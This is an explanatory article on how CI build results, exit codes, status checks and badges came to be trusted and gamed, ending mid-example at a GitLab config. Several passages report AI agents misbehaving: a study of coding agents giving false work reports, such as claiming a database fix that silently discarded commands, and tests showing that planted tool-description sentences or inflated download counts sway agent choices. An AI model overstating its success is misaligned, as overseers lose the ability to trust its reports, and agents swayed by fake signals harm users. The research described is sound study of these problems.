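# Software build and test status indicators: how they became trusted, gamed and standardized, and what they teach about completion signals for AI agents

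## What do a green build, a coverage percentage and a status badge say?

Software build and test status indicators are short signals about a program's condition, such as a green or red mark beside a change, a percentage, or a small image with the word "passing" on a project's front page. Teams use them to decide which changes may enter a shared code base and which versions may be released to users. Most come from continuous integration (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing every change to a shared code base on a server. Each run, called a build, turns the source code into a working program and then runs the tests. Programmers call a build green if it passes overall and red if it fails. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), the latest version of an article first published in 2001, links the colours to testing tools whose progress bar stayed green while the tests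 passed and turned red if any failed. Fowler reserves the name CI for teams whose members also merge their work at least once a day, and complains that many teams say they practise CI without merging that often.

AI agents now issue completion signals too. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and changing files or other systems. A completion signal is any message or state that others take to mean that a task is done, whoever issues it. When an agent finishes with "done, all tests pass", that message, like a green build, takes the place of a long record that hardly anyone will read. People who rely on the message have to work out how much of the record it represents, as software teams have had to do with builds for decades.

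### From an assertion to an exit status

pytest's *Get Started*, a beginner's page for a test program in the Python language, has an example small enough to follow all the way up. A file contains a function that adds one to whatever number it receives. The same file contains a test, which is a piece of code that runs part of a program and checks what comes out. The check itself is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass; here, that the function turns 3 into 5. The function returns 4, so the test fails, and pytest prints the offending line, its place in the file and the two values side by side: 4 == 5.

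Suppose a developer now changes the function so that it adds two. The test passes. In its brief mode, pytest prints only a dot and a count of passed tests.

pytest therefore gave almost no evidence for the pass, although it had given evidence for the failure. The dot doesn't show that the test tried only one number. A function that ignored its input and always returned 5 would have produced the same dot. So would the original function, if the developer had changed the 5 in the test to a 4 instead of changing the function. pytest can't determine whether the function or the test was wrong.

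A project may have hundreds of tests, but when they finish, the test program returns a single number, its exit status, to the program that started it. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page in the manual for the Bash command line, gives the convention that zero means success and any other number means failure. This looks backwards, but the manual explains that it gives a command one well-defined way to report success and many ways to report what went wrong. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest uses seven numbers. Zero means that it found tests and all of them passed, and 1 means that some failed. The others cover an interruption by the user, an internal error, a mistyped command, too many warnings and, with code 5, a run in which pytest found no tests. Code 5 is a sensible precaution, because an empty set of tests contains no failures and a cruder program might report it as a pass.

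An exit status of zero doesn't show how many tests ran, what they were called or what they compared. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* describes two markers for setting tests aside. Developers can skip a test, for instance because it makes sense only on Windows, or mark it as expected to fail because of a known bug. By default, neither a skipped test nor an expected failure makes the run fail. pytest counts both groups in its printed summary and gives details on request, but the exit status omits even the counts. A run in which 900 tests pass can therefore return the same zero as a run in which 300 pass and 600 are skipped.

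### From a job to a build

The developer saves the change as a commit, a recorded version of the code with its own ID, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared code. On GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source projects, opening a pull request can start the CI run.

The server usually tests slightly different code from what the developer wrote. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that a pull request's tests run by default on the merged result, meaning the shared code with the change already included. Fowler shows why with an example of two changes that each work alone but fail together. A programmer finishes a feature with all tests passing, then pulls in a colleague's latest work, and a test fails. The colleague had moved some logic out of a function and into the code that calls it, and had updated every caller except the new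 one, which existed only on the first programmer's machine.

On the server, the work runs in jobs. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) defines a job as an automated process that copies one version of the code into an environment and runs a series of tasks there, such as compiling the code and running the tests. GitHub then converts the exit status into a word. According to *Setting exit codes for actions*, zero becomes "success" and every other number becomes "failure". All six of pytest's nonzero exit codes therefore become "failure", so a bug and a mistyped command produce the same red mark. Travis CI, the service that Gallaba and colleagues studied, kept slightly more detail. It marked a job "errored" if it broke during setup, "failed" if it broke in the main phase, and "cancelled" if somebody stopped it.

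One build often needs several jobs because a project has to work in several environments. If a team supports four versions of Ruby and three of Java, Travis CI creates twelve jobs, one for each combination. The 680,209 builds in Gallaba and colleagues' dataset had between one and 252 jobs each, with a median of three. A rule is then needed to combine the job results into one result for the build. Fowler's rule is that "99.9% green is still red", meaning that any failing test fails the build.

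A passing build on Travis CI could still contain failed jobs, because teams could mark a job as allowed to fail. Gallaba and colleagues found at least one such ignored failure in 12% of 496,240 passing builds. At least 44% of failing builds included jobs that had passed, so the change worked in some settings and broke in others. The builds came from open-source projects on a single service, and the exact shares may differ elsewhere. But any scheme that lets a team exempt a job can hide a failure behind a passing result, and any scheme that reports one result for several settings can hide differences between them.

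### From a status check to a badge

The CI service now sends the outcome to GitHub as a status check, a named result (such as "tests: success") attached to one exact version of the code. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commit statuses*, the message contains one of four states (error, failure, pending or success), a label for the sender, and optionally a short description and a link to the full output. GitHub recommends including the link. A reader can use it to trace the result back to the line with 4 == 5, instead of seeing only the state and the sender's name.

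When several services report on the same commit, GitHub combines their statuses. The combined status is a failure if the latest status under any label is an error or failure, and a success only if the latest status under every label is a success. GitHub's *Commit Status API*, the post that announced the feature, says that a status can't be changed once attached, but the page displays only the most recent one. A check that fails twice and then passes therefore leaves three records but appears only as a success.

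GitHub does not verify the message, either. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone who can write to a repository (a project's store of code) can set the state of any status check in it. GitHub's instructions include a sample command that marks a commit as a success and adds the description "The build succeeded!" The command works even if no build has run. GitHub guarantees only that a particular account attached this result to this commit at this time, which is useful but much less than most people read into a green tick.

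A status badge is a small image on a project's page that shows a status or a number. GitHub's *Adding a workflow status badge* describes one that shows "passing" or "failing" for a workflow, GitHub's term for a configured set of jobs. By default the badge shows the state of the project's default branch, its main line of development. If the workflow has never run there, the badge shows the most recent run on any other branch. A maintainer can choose the branch in the image's URL but can't specify a commit, so a visitor who downloads last year's release sees the result for newer code. One workflow's latest result on one branch is weak evidence that a project is stable, although Microsoft's training page *Examine workflow badges* tells maintainers that badges let contributors see at once whether it is.

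A project that runs 200 tests in each of twelve jobs produces 2,400 results for every change, but a visitor sees only one coloured word on the status badge. The badge doesn't show which results the team exempted or which tests are missing.

### What the percentage adds

Coverage partly fills that last gap. It is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests, and many projects show it on a second badge. In the pytest example, the function has one working line and the test runs it, so the function's coverage is 100%. It was also 100% before the repair, when the test failed, and it would be 100% for the function that always returns 5. Coverage counts every line that runs, whether or not an assertion checks the result.

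Low coverage is therefore more reliable evidence than high coverage. Tests can't check lines they don't run, so a low figure shows that much of the code is untested, but a high figure may not mean that the code is well tested. Fowler's *Test Coverage* (2012) recommends using coverage to find the untested parts of a program and says it is of little use as a grade for the tests. Fowler considers a figure below 50% a sign of trouble and says careful testing usually reaches the upper 80s or 90s. He is suspicious of 100%, because it suggests that somebody was writing tests to raise the figure.

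### Did it run, did it pass, and is the work right?

A green mark involves three questions, though people tend to read it as the answer to one. The three questions are handled very differently in the chain above.

A status indicator doesn't always show whether the check ran at all, because there is no single convention for reporting that nothing happened. pytest treats an empty set of tests as an error. GitHub's combined status is "pending" when no service has reported. But a job that GitHub skips reports "Success", and according to GitHub it will not block a merge even if the check is required. Each convention is defensible, but a reader who sees only the colour cannot tell which one produced it.

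These indicators are best at showing whether the check passed, but even that result depends on someone's earlier decisions about which failures and which attempt count.

People want to know whether passing shows that the work is right. The computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra gave the classic answer in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), which is that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence." He reasoned that trying every possible computation would take millions of years even for a simple program on the fastest machine, so any set of tests covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of important ones. If the little function accepts any 64-bit whole number, it has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. The test tries one of them, and a computer that tried a billion every second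 would need more than 580 years to try them all.

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the saying in its title has limits. If a function has few enough possible inputs, tests can try them all and prove that it is correct. Dijkstra also thought confidence in a program was possible, but he wanted it to come from reasoning about the program's structure, with few or no tests. Even exhaustive tests can check for the wrong result. If the customer wanted a function that adds one and the tests expect a different result, the function can pass them all and still be wrong. Fowler accepts that tests cannot prove the absence of bugs, but defends them because even imperfect tests catch a lot of bugs when they are run often.

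The same three questions apply to an agent's closing message, but the answers are harder to establish. Programs carry a test result from the assertion to the badge by fixed rules, even if they drop detail along the way. An agent writes its own report, and nothing forces that report to match what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to fix a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent said it had fixed the problem, but its new routine for setting up the tables discarded every command it was supposed to run. The study sorted 339 such claims into four groups: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. It started from cases in which a user objected and the agent then conceded the point, so the collection illustrates what false reports look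 like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Some tests of AI agents already include a machine-readable completion signal. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots, an agent should finish by calling a command named "done" with a written report and a claim of success or failure. The agent must judge success from camera images, the robot's state and other feedback, without seeing the result from the separate program that scores the attempt. *CodeActionBench* distinguishes attempts that hit a budget limit before the agent made a claim from attempts in which the agent's claim was wrong.

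## How did a build result come to decide what may be merged and released?

Build results gained authority slowly. In the 1990s, teams used them to detect breaks already in their shared code. Twenty years later, teams could set their servers to reject any change without a passing result.

### Daily builds at Microsoft

A team has to compile and link the thousands of files in a large program before it can run. *Daily Build and Smoke Test* (McConnell, 1996) describes how Microsoft and some other companies built the whole product every day and then ran a smoke test, a fairly simple check of whether the product "smokes" when it runs. A good build had to compile, link, pass the smoke test and contain no bug that stopped the program from starting or made it hazardous to use. This standard was deliberately low, and meeting it meant only that the product was stable enough for more thorough testing.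 A complete build of Windows NT 3.0, which had 5.6 million lines of code in 40,000 files, still took up to 19 hours on several machines.

*How Microsoft Builds Software* (Cusumano and Selby, 1997) describes how developers at Microsoft added changes to a product, based on two and a half years of observation and interviews with 38 people. A developer copied some files from the master version, changed them, made a private build and tested it. The developer then checked in the changes, adding them to the master version, by a fixed hour such as 2 p.m. or 5 p.m. An automated test ran as part of the check-in. After the deadline, a colleague called the build master built the whole product from the master version.

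If that build failed, the faulty code was already in the master version, and whoever had broken the build had to repair it at once. McConnell lists the penalties some teams added: a lollipop taped to the culprit's door until the repair was done, a set of goat horns to wear, or $5 for the morale fund. Developers on Windows NT, Windows 95 and Excel carried beepers late in their projects and could be called in at 3 a.m. if the build broke. Managers decided when to ship using a small set of figures, such as how many bugs were newly opened, fixed and still active, so the build result didn't settle the release date.

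### Tinderbox and the rule against breaking the build

Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, built its software once a day. O'Duinn (2014), in *farewell to tinderbox*, recalls that release engineers started the build at 10 a.m., and that everyone who had checked in code the day before had to be in the office to help if it failed. Nobody could add more code until the build worked, which sometimes took all day and occasionally several days. Building twice a day would have halved the number of changes to sort through each time, but everyone would have had to stop work twice as often.

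In April 1997 the release engineers automated the job. Their server, Tinderbox, repeatedly built the latest code and posted each result on a web page that every developer could see. Good builds appeared in green and bad ones in red. The green columns reminded people of trees, so "the tree is green" came to mean it was safe to check in code, and a broken tree was "burning". O'Duinn isn't sure that Netscape had the idea first. Some veterans remembered an earlier system at the computer maker SGI that announced over the building's loudspeakers who had broken the build.

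Mozilla's *tinderbox* page describes a server that received a status and a log by email from each build machine and displayed them in a table, with a "guilty" column naming people who had recently checked in code. Under the system's rules, nobody could check in code while any build was failing, except to fix it. Anyone who checked in code had to watch the table until every platform was green. Frequent offenders lost the right to check in, and developers who left a repair to somebody else owed that person a bribe, traditionally tequila.

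Tinderbox was less good at connecting a result with one change. It built in a continuous loop, so a single build could contain several people's work, and it sorted results by time. By 2007 Mozilla had about 86 types of build machine, each with its own column, and developers had to compare columns that no longer fitted on a screen. To find faults faster, Mozilla moved to a system that ran builds for each check-in and grouped the results by check-in. This was also a step towards automatic gates, because a server can't sensibly accept or reject a change based on a result that another change may have caused.

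### When tests became part of the build

Fowler points out in *Continuous Integration* that a build traditionally included only the steps needed to make a program run. He gives JUnit, a Java testing tool that Kent Beck and Erich Gamma wrote in the late 1990s, much of the credit for adding tests to the build. He traces the phrase "green build" to progress bars like JUnit's, but Netscape was colouring good builds green in 1997, so the phrase may have more than one origin.

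Beck also developed Extreme Programming, a method in which programmers test constantly and combine their work every few hours. According to Trunk Based Development's *Continuous Integration (CI)*, his team was practising continuous integration in 1996 on a compensation system for the carmaker Chrysler. Agile Alliance says continuous integration was included among Extreme Programming's core practices in 1998. It dates Fowler's article, written with Matthew Foemmel, to 2000, while Fowler dates it to 2001.

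Fowler quotes Beck's version of the social rule: "nobody has a higher priority task than fixing the build". In practice, a couple of people usually fix a broken build, and the best fix is often to revert the latest change so that everyone else can keep working. Fowler also says that developers may consider their integration complete only when the build on the CI server is green. A green build, which at first meant that there was no alarm, therefore also became a signal of completion.

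CruiseControl, which Agile Alliance dates to 2001, made the practice easier to copy. Fowler describes it as an open-source CI server that several people at his company, ThoughtWorks, originally built. He calls it the first CI service, but Tinderbox came earlier.

Teams also put the build result on physical displays. Some wired up a red and a green lava lamp, which take a while to warm up, and tried to fix a broken build before the red one started to bubble. One team that had trouble producing stable builds hung up a year's calendar and put a green sticker on every day with at least one good build and a red one on the others. It took the calendar down once nearly every day was green. These displays had no control over the code and worked only if people cared about them.

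### From a warning to a locked merge button

From about 2011, Travis CI offered CI as a hosted service, so a project no longer needed its own build server. At first, it reported on pull requests by posting comments from an automated account called travisbot. Travis CI's *Pull Requests Just Got Even More Awesome* (2012) reports more than 17,000 pull requests built this way.

On 4 September 2012 GitHub launched commit statuses, and Travis CI's results moved from the pull request's discussion to the area around its merge button. Travis CI greeted the change with "All green, good to merge!" But GitHub only showed a warning with the merge button if the status wasn't a success. Anyone who could merge before could still do so, and GitHub explained that "we just warn you about it". On the same day, a contributor to *GitHub commit status API* (2012), a mailing-list thread among developers of the D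 programming language, pointed out that the status belonged to the last commit on the proposed branch, and that this commit might build by itself but fail once merged.

Three years later, GitHub let projects block a merge instead of only showing a warning. GitHub's *Protected branches and required status checks* announced that a project could mark certain checks as required and disable the merge button until they passed. GitHub's *Ensure your app is ready for Protected Branches* (2015) explains that GitHub refuses to move a protected branch to a new commit unless that commit, or another with identical files, has a "success" for every required check. Programs that use GitHub's programming interface receive an error, so a script can't get around the disabled button. GitHub also suggested checks unrelated to testing, such as one that passes only when the author has signed a legal agreement or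 when three senior engineers have commented that they reviewed the change.

Developers of the MariaDB database wanted this because errors in one person's code reached everybody else. They were supposed to run the tests themselves and check the CI results after adding their code, but according to MariaDB's *Protected branches*, people were sometimes careless or in a hurry. Mozilla's web-testing team adopted the new feature within a month, and according to its minutes (2015), none of its repositories would now accept a pull request unless the Travis CI build passed. GitHub now prevented this team's developers from doing what the old Tinderbox rule had only told them not to do.

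### Testing the combination that will be merged

The first version of required checks allowed a pull request to be merged only if it contained the latest shared code, so that the checks covered the combined code. This caught changes that touched different lines but broke the program together, as in Fowler's example of the moved logic. But every merge made all the other open pull requests out of date. If ten were ready at once and every developer updated after every merge, the server would run the checks ten times, then nine, then eight, and so on, for a total of 55 runs.

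GitHub (2016) acknowledged that the extra runs were a burden for busy teams and let projects drop the requirement while keeping the checks. By then, more than 100,000 people were pushing code to protected branches nearly 300,000 times a week. SymPy, a Python mathematics library, had held off on compulsory tests because of the strict version. On the day of the change, Meurer told SymPy's developers in *GitHub protected branches* (2016) that he had made the Travis CI tests compulsory. This protected SymPy less than the strict version would have, since two pull requests could each pass alone and still break the shared code together.

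Merge queues close that gap. Jane Street's *making never break the build scale* describes the simplest version, a program that combines each pull request with the latest shared code and tests the result before accepting it. Graydon Hoare, who created the Rust programming language, stated the aim in his "Not Rocket Science Rule": "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests" (quoted in Aitchison, 2022, *The Not Rocket Science Rule Of Software Engineering*). His own program for this, *bors*, dates from early in Rust's life.

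GitHub added a merge queue to its own service in 2023. A developer whose pull request meets the requirements adds it to the queue instead of merging it directly (GitHub, *Pull request merge queue*, 2023). If A, B and C are waiting in that order, the queue uses temporary branches to test the shared code with A, then with A and B, then with all three. If everything passes, each new version of the shared code has been tested exactly as it will exist. Ten pull requests need 20 test runs, ten before they join the queue and ten in it, instead of 55. A failure adds runs, because if B fails, C must be tested again without it. GitHub merges hundreds of its own pull requests a day this way (GitHub, 2024).

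Some people can still move a change to the front of a merge queue. When the feature left its trial period, GitHub (2023) limited this ability to administrators by default, at least for its enterprise customers. Until then, anyone with permission to change the code could do it.

### Gates at Google

Google uses test results to control both merging and release. As Micco explains in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016), all of a project's tests must pass before a developer can submit a change to the shared code. The tests run again afterwards, and all must pass with the latest code before the project can be released. An average project has about 1,000 tests, and one failure is enough to hold up a release. Micco's post is mainly about the problems this rule causes when tests fail at random.

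A team may also want a second round of tests because the first has to be quick. Fowler recommends an initial build of about ten minutes, in which fast stand-ins replace slow parts such as a real database. A later stage uses the real database and may take a couple of hours, so it may not run after every change. Merging then depends on a weaker set of tests than the full one, because developers won't wait for the full set several times a day. When the later stage finds a bug, Fowler advises adding a test to the first stage that would have caught it.

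### Does continuous integration improve software?

Teams let build results decide what could be merged and released without much measured evidence that it would help. McConnell wrote in *The Bottom Line on the Daily Build and Smoke Test*, part of *Rapid Development*, that he knew of no quantitative data on how daily builds affected schedules, only anecdotal reports.

*The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (Soares, Sizilio and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 101 studies published between 2003 and 2019 and found 125 claims about CI's effects in 38 of them. Most of the claims were favourable. Projects with CI tended to have more tests, release more often and find defects earlier. The evidence on speed was mixed. Some studies found that CI accelerated integration, but in one of them, pull requests in 47 of 87 projects stayed open longer after the projects adopted CI. Another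 study found that projects resolved issues more slowly after adopting CI, while a third found that open-source projects resolved them faster.

Only five of the 38 papers had a control or comparison group. This is a serious weakness because projects don't adopt CI at random. A project that is gaining contributors and becoming better organized might both adopt CI and release more often as a result.

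It is also unclear what many of the studies were measuring. Soares and colleagues looked for seven criteria that a study might use to decide whether a project practised CI, including how often people merged, whether the tests were automatic and how long the build took. Forty-three of the 101 studies used none of them. This is partly excusable for 28 of the 43, which relied on sources such as interviews, surveys and build logs and didn't examine the projects' development directly. The most common criterion in the other studies was that the project had a CI service, and nine studies required nothing else.

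Using a CI service doesn't mean a project follows CI practices. Soares and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,270 open-source projects on Travis CI in which about 60% didn't follow them properly. Some merged rarely or had low coverage, and 85% had let certain builds stay broken for more than four days. A study that counts all of these projects as CI users could miss a benefit of doing CI properly. It could also attribute to CI the effects of something else the projects had in common.

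The review also doesn't show whether a gate works better than a display, because none of its 31 categories of effect separates teams that block a merge after a failure from teams that only show the failure. Fowler is lukewarm about gates. He thinks a good team should rarely see a red build on its main line, and that the embarrassment of one teaches people to avoid the next. That seems plausible for a small team that shares a room and a build-status lamp, but seeing the results wasn't enough for MariaDB's developers.

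### Why teams accepted the signal

Measured benefits can't have persuaded the early adopters, so the way CI servers produce their results probably did. Tinderbox ran builds automatically, so a developer in a hurry couldn't skip them. Speed also helped. Extreme Programming limited builds to ten minutes, and Soares and colleagues warn that teams may give up on CI if builds take longer. According to one study they reviewed, programmers can more easily find the lines that caused a fault if they hear of it soon after making the change.

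Everyone could also see the result. At Netscape, this meant that any developer could help find the cause of a failure, which had previously been left to a few release engineers and whoever they summoned. On GitHub, visible results also helped CI spread. In *Heard It through the Gitvine*, Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) used the badges on project pages to track the adoption of 12 testing and quality tools across npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Projects were more likely to adopt a tool if they shared contributors with projects that already used it, and sharing contributors had a stronger effect than depending on those projects' code.

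The build result's most important property was probably that it didn't come from the author of the change. Authors usually believe their work is finished, and a mistake may not show up on their own computers. If a developer forgets to add a new file to the repository, the program still runs on that developer's machine but fails on a server that has only the repository's contents. In one study that Soares and colleagues reviewed, several developers said their teams treated a build as broken if it failed on the CI server, even when it worked on the author's computer.

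The server is independent only in how it runs the tests. Fowler expects programmers to write tests along with each new feature, so the person whose code is being tested often writes some of the tests. Making the check required can apply those tests to everyone's changes, but it can't make a weak test stricter. Soares and colleagues found three claims that CI creates false confidence because developers "blindly trust in tests", all from two studies by the same researchers.

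## Do badges tell outsiders anything true about a project?

A developer who doubts a green build on their own team can open its log or ask a colleague what the tests cover. Outsiders rarely go that far. Someone choosing among a dozen packages for handling dates can usually read the code and test history of each, but that takes hours, and a row of badges takes seconds to read. But maintainers choose which badges to show, and they want people to use their package.

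### Signals that are hard to fake

Signalling theory, which economists and biologists developed in the 1970s, explains when to believe a sign of a hidden quality. In *Signals in Social Supernets*, Donath (2007) states that a signal is reliable only if faking it would leave the faker worse off. Assessment signals are reliable because nobody can produce them without having the quality. Lifting a 500-pound weight, for example, shows strength because a weaker person can't do it. A conventional signal has its meaning only by agreement, and anyone can produce it, such as an age on an online profile, where 24 is as easy to type as 62. Conventional signals can still be reliable if somebody punishes abuse, as the police do when a private driver uses a siren.

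Donath adds that a costly signal is reliable only about the resource spent on it, which matters for badges. An expensive car shows that its owner is rich, but not that the owner is attractive.

*Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applied the theory to badges and sorted them into three groups. Some show tested results, which an outside service works out by analysing the project. These include build status, test coverage and how outdated the project's dependencies are (the other packages it relies on). Others show looked-up facts, such as the latest version number or monthly downloads. The rest are bare statements, such as the licence, a link to a chat room, or "PRs welcome", which invites strangers to send pull requests. Trockman and colleagues counted only tested results as assessment signals.

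A maintainer has to set up a CI service and keep the build working to earn a "passing" badge, but the tests can be trivial. The badge is therefore good evidence, by Donath's rule about cars, that the project runs automatic builds, but weak evidence that its code is correct. It is also only an image, and one satirical badge is green whatever the code does. Some badge programmes publish criteria that a project must meet, but an ordinary build badge has none beyond the project's own tests.

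### What 294,941 packages showed

In July 2017, Trockman and colleagues collected 294,941 packages from npm, the JavaScript package registry, and traced the history of each project's front page on GitHub. They found 88 kinds of badge. Of the packages, 46% had at least one badge, and 31.5% had a build badge from Travis CI.

They also surveyed developers and got replies from 32 maintainers and 57 occasional contributors, about 15% of those who received the invitation. Among the maintainers, who put up the badges, 88% agreed that the presence of badges indicates a project's quality, compared with 53% of the contributors, who were meant to read them. Some maintainers hoped to convey a lot, for instance that their code was "built with love". Of the contributors, 61% said badges didn't affect whether they contributed to a project.

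Trockman and colleagues then checked in three steps whether packages with badges tend to have the qualities that developers associate with those badges. First, they compared packages that had a badge with packages that didn't. Next, they predicted each quality from other information visible to visitors, such as downloads and GitHub stars (the site's version of likes), and checked whether adding the badges improved the prediction. Finally, they followed packages for nine months before and nine months after their first badge, looking for a jump when the badge appeared and a different trend afterwards. The second and third steps matter because a popular project may have both badges and good tests because many people work on it.

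Trockman and colleagues group build, coverage and a few other badges as quality-assurance badges. These badges were a strong sign that a package had tests. The researchers could find no test code in 39.3% of all packages, but 93.5% of those with a quality-assurance badge had some. After they controlled for the other visible signs, a badge was associated with 18 times the odds of having tests, which would raise a 50% chance to about 95%.

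The badges were a much weaker sign of how thorough the tests were. Among packages with tests, those with a quality-assurance badge had test suites about 18% larger, other things being equal. Size was measured in bytes of test code, which a project can increase without testing anything new. When a package that already had tests added its first quality-assurance badge, its test suite grew slightly around that month, and then the old trend resumed.

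Trockman and colleagues tested whether outsiders send more tests to a project that displays a badge about its testing. One maintainer had said that with a coverage badge, people include tests "as not to decrease coverage". Packages with and without the badge barely differed in the share of pull requests that included tests. Cliff's delta, the probability that a randomly chosen package with the badge scores higher than one without it minus the probability that it scores lower, was 0.03 for this share and 0.55 for the size of test suites. Following 324 packages over time gave a more favourable result. The share rose by 23% on average when the badge appeared and then slowly declined, though a little more slowly if the project also showed its coverage.

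The researchers measured how fresh a package's dependencies were by giving each dependency one point for every small update it had missed, five for every medium one and 20 for every major one. Packages with a dependency badge had slightly fresher dependencies (a Cliff's delta of 0.10). Adding badges to the predictive model only raised the share of variation it explained from 17.3% to 17.4%. But scores improved by a factor of about 2.5 when a package adopted its first badge. The improvement then faded, about 80% more slowly if the badge was about dependencies.

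Badges that only state information were better signals than signalling theory predicts. Packages with an information badge, such as a licence or version number, also had larger test suites and fresher dependencies, although a licence badge requires neither. Trockman and colleagues suspect that maintainers add badges during a general clean-up, when they also update dependencies and write tests. Their adoption data fit this explanation. Of the packages with several kinds of badge, 82% had added them within 24 hours, and only 13% of packages with badges changed any of them more than 15 days after adding the first. Badges may therefore mainly show that someone once spent a day tidying the project, which would also explain why the improvements fade.

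Projects with badges advertising support, usually through a link to a chat room, took about 30% longer to close reported issues than comparable projects, the opposite of what an outsider would expect. The sample was small, and the projects may have been solving problems in the chat room instead.

The study's largest limitation is that it recorded only whether a badge was present, not what it showed. A package with a "failing" badge counted the same as one with a "passing" badge, and 20% coverage counted the same as 95%. The results can't show whether a passing badge is a better sign than a failing one, which is what most visitors would want to know. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the badge from that of the practice behind it. A project that adopts Travis CI usually adds the badge around the same time, so the tests may have improved because of the CI service rather than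 the badge. In a preliminary check, Trockman and colleagues identified Travis CI users by their configuration files instead, and the badge seemed to add only a small effect of its own.

The build badge may also be less informative now. In 2017, about a third of npm packages had a Travis CI badge. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026), a study of 10,000 projects, found that more than 70% had a folder for GitHub's own automated workflows. These are different groups of projects, but if most projects run automatic builds, doing so no longer distinguishes a project much.

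### A broader sample, weaker evidence

Li, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Quality Assurance Badges in Open-Source Software?*, looked beyond JavaScript to the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects in each of ten programming languages. They found quality-assurance badges on 29.3% of the 100,000 projects, ranging from 12.8% for Shell to 41.2% for TypeScript. Nearly 94% of the projects with such badges showed a build status, and a third showed coverage. The rarest badge, shown by only 19 projects, was a mutation testing score. It would also be the hardest to earn with empty tests, because mutation testing plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

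Projects with quality-assurance badges had fewer bug-fixing commits, more test code and more stars, all statistically significant relationships. Li and colleagues take the fewer bug-fixing commits as a sign of better code, but having fewer could also mean that a project fixes fewer of its bugs. The researchers identified bug fixes only by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug".

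The size of the effects is a more serious problem. In the published model, having a badge is associated with 0.00003 fewer bug-fixing commits per project and 0.007 more lines of test code. Unless the model used rescaled variables, these differences are too small to matter. The model explains 88% of the variation in bug-fixing commits, but mostly because projects with more commits overall also have more that fix bugs. Li and colleagues also compared projects with their own earlier versions, from just before the first badge, and found relationships in the same direction. That comparison is hard to interpret because the later version includes all the earlier one's history. The study is good evidence of how common these badges are, but it adds little to the npm results on whether they are true.

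### Buying popularity

Badges that show stars or downloads can display an accurate count even if the popularity is fake. GitHub stars, for example, cost as little as $0.10 each. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) tested whether fake popularity misleads developers.

Researchers started with 622 packages newly listed on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, in April 2023. They asked people they knew to star 100 of them, chosen at random, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 packages in that group. The median number of stars rose by 20 for packages starred only by acquaintances and by 69 for those that also received bought stars. Neither group had a detectable increase in downloads, pull requests or reported issues over the next five months.

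In a second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,823 packages 100 times, while 19,142 others served as a comparison. If a higher count attracted users, the gap between the two groups should have widened after the script stopped. The gap stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months.

These results are convincing for the typical package, but not for every one. A few very popular packages dominate the averages, so the second experiment couldn't rule out an average gain of thousands of downloads a day. The interventions were also deliberately small, and the new packages in the first experiment may have had few visitors. Shen and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to look beyond a star count because a bad dependency can break their own software.

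Larger manipulations may work, at least for a while. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked suspected fake stars across GitHub and found that the stars promoted a project for less than two months, then became a liability. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that a security researcher inflated the download count of an add-on for the AI assistant Clawdbot, which led developers in seven countries to install it. That add-on had reached the top of the download chart, whereas Shen and colleagues kept their numbers too low to make a project trend. Inflated counts may work more by changing which packages people see first than by persuading people who compare packages.

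### Which cues do AI agents follow?

AI agents now make some of these choices, though rarely. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests written by agents and found that 29.5% imported a library but only 1.3% added a new dependency.

When a model isn't told which library to use, it may choose one without looking at any badge. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, all now old, hundreds of Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used fewer than 40 libraries across all the tasks. The models used NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. They weren't shown any project pages, so these choices probably came from training, where popular libraries appear most often.

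When models do see tool descriptions, the wording can strongly affect which tool they use. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and added a sentence to the description of one. With "This function is actively maintained", GPT-4.1 correctly used that tool more than four times as often as the other, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B used it 1.8 times as often. A claim of 10,000 GitHub stars gave only a slight advantage with GPT-4.1. These sentences are purely conventional signals, since adding one takes no effort and no service checks it.

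An experiment on online shopping suggests that instructions can weaken such effects. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an "Overall Pick" badge made AI agents much more likely to choose a product. When the researchers told the agents to ignore a product's position on the page and put price first, the badge's estimated effect fell from 2.2 to 0.3 on the same statistical scale. But a shop's recommendation differs from a build badge. The closest case to choosing a package is a single test by the security company Silverfort, described in *Hijacking trust*. An agent picked an add-on with inflated downloads and cited its high score.

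Shen and colleagues propose a direct test, in which researchers vary packages' stars and downloads and see which packages agents choose. The test could usefully vary build and coverage badges too. An agent needs badges less than a hurried developer does, because it can often download a package, run its tests and look up its known vulnerabilities within minutes. But agents don't reliably make these checks. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people, and found that agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases.

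## How can a build be green when something failed?

A failed test turns a build red only if every program between the test and the final result passes the failure on. Teams sometimes block the failure on purpose by exempting a job they know is broken. They can also block it by accident with a single character in a shell script.

### Jobs that may fail

GitLab, a rival of GitHub with its own CI service, lets a team exempt a job with one line. In this example, which leaves out the set-up commands, a project runs its tests on the current version of Python and on one still in development:

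```yaml
test-current:
  image: python:3
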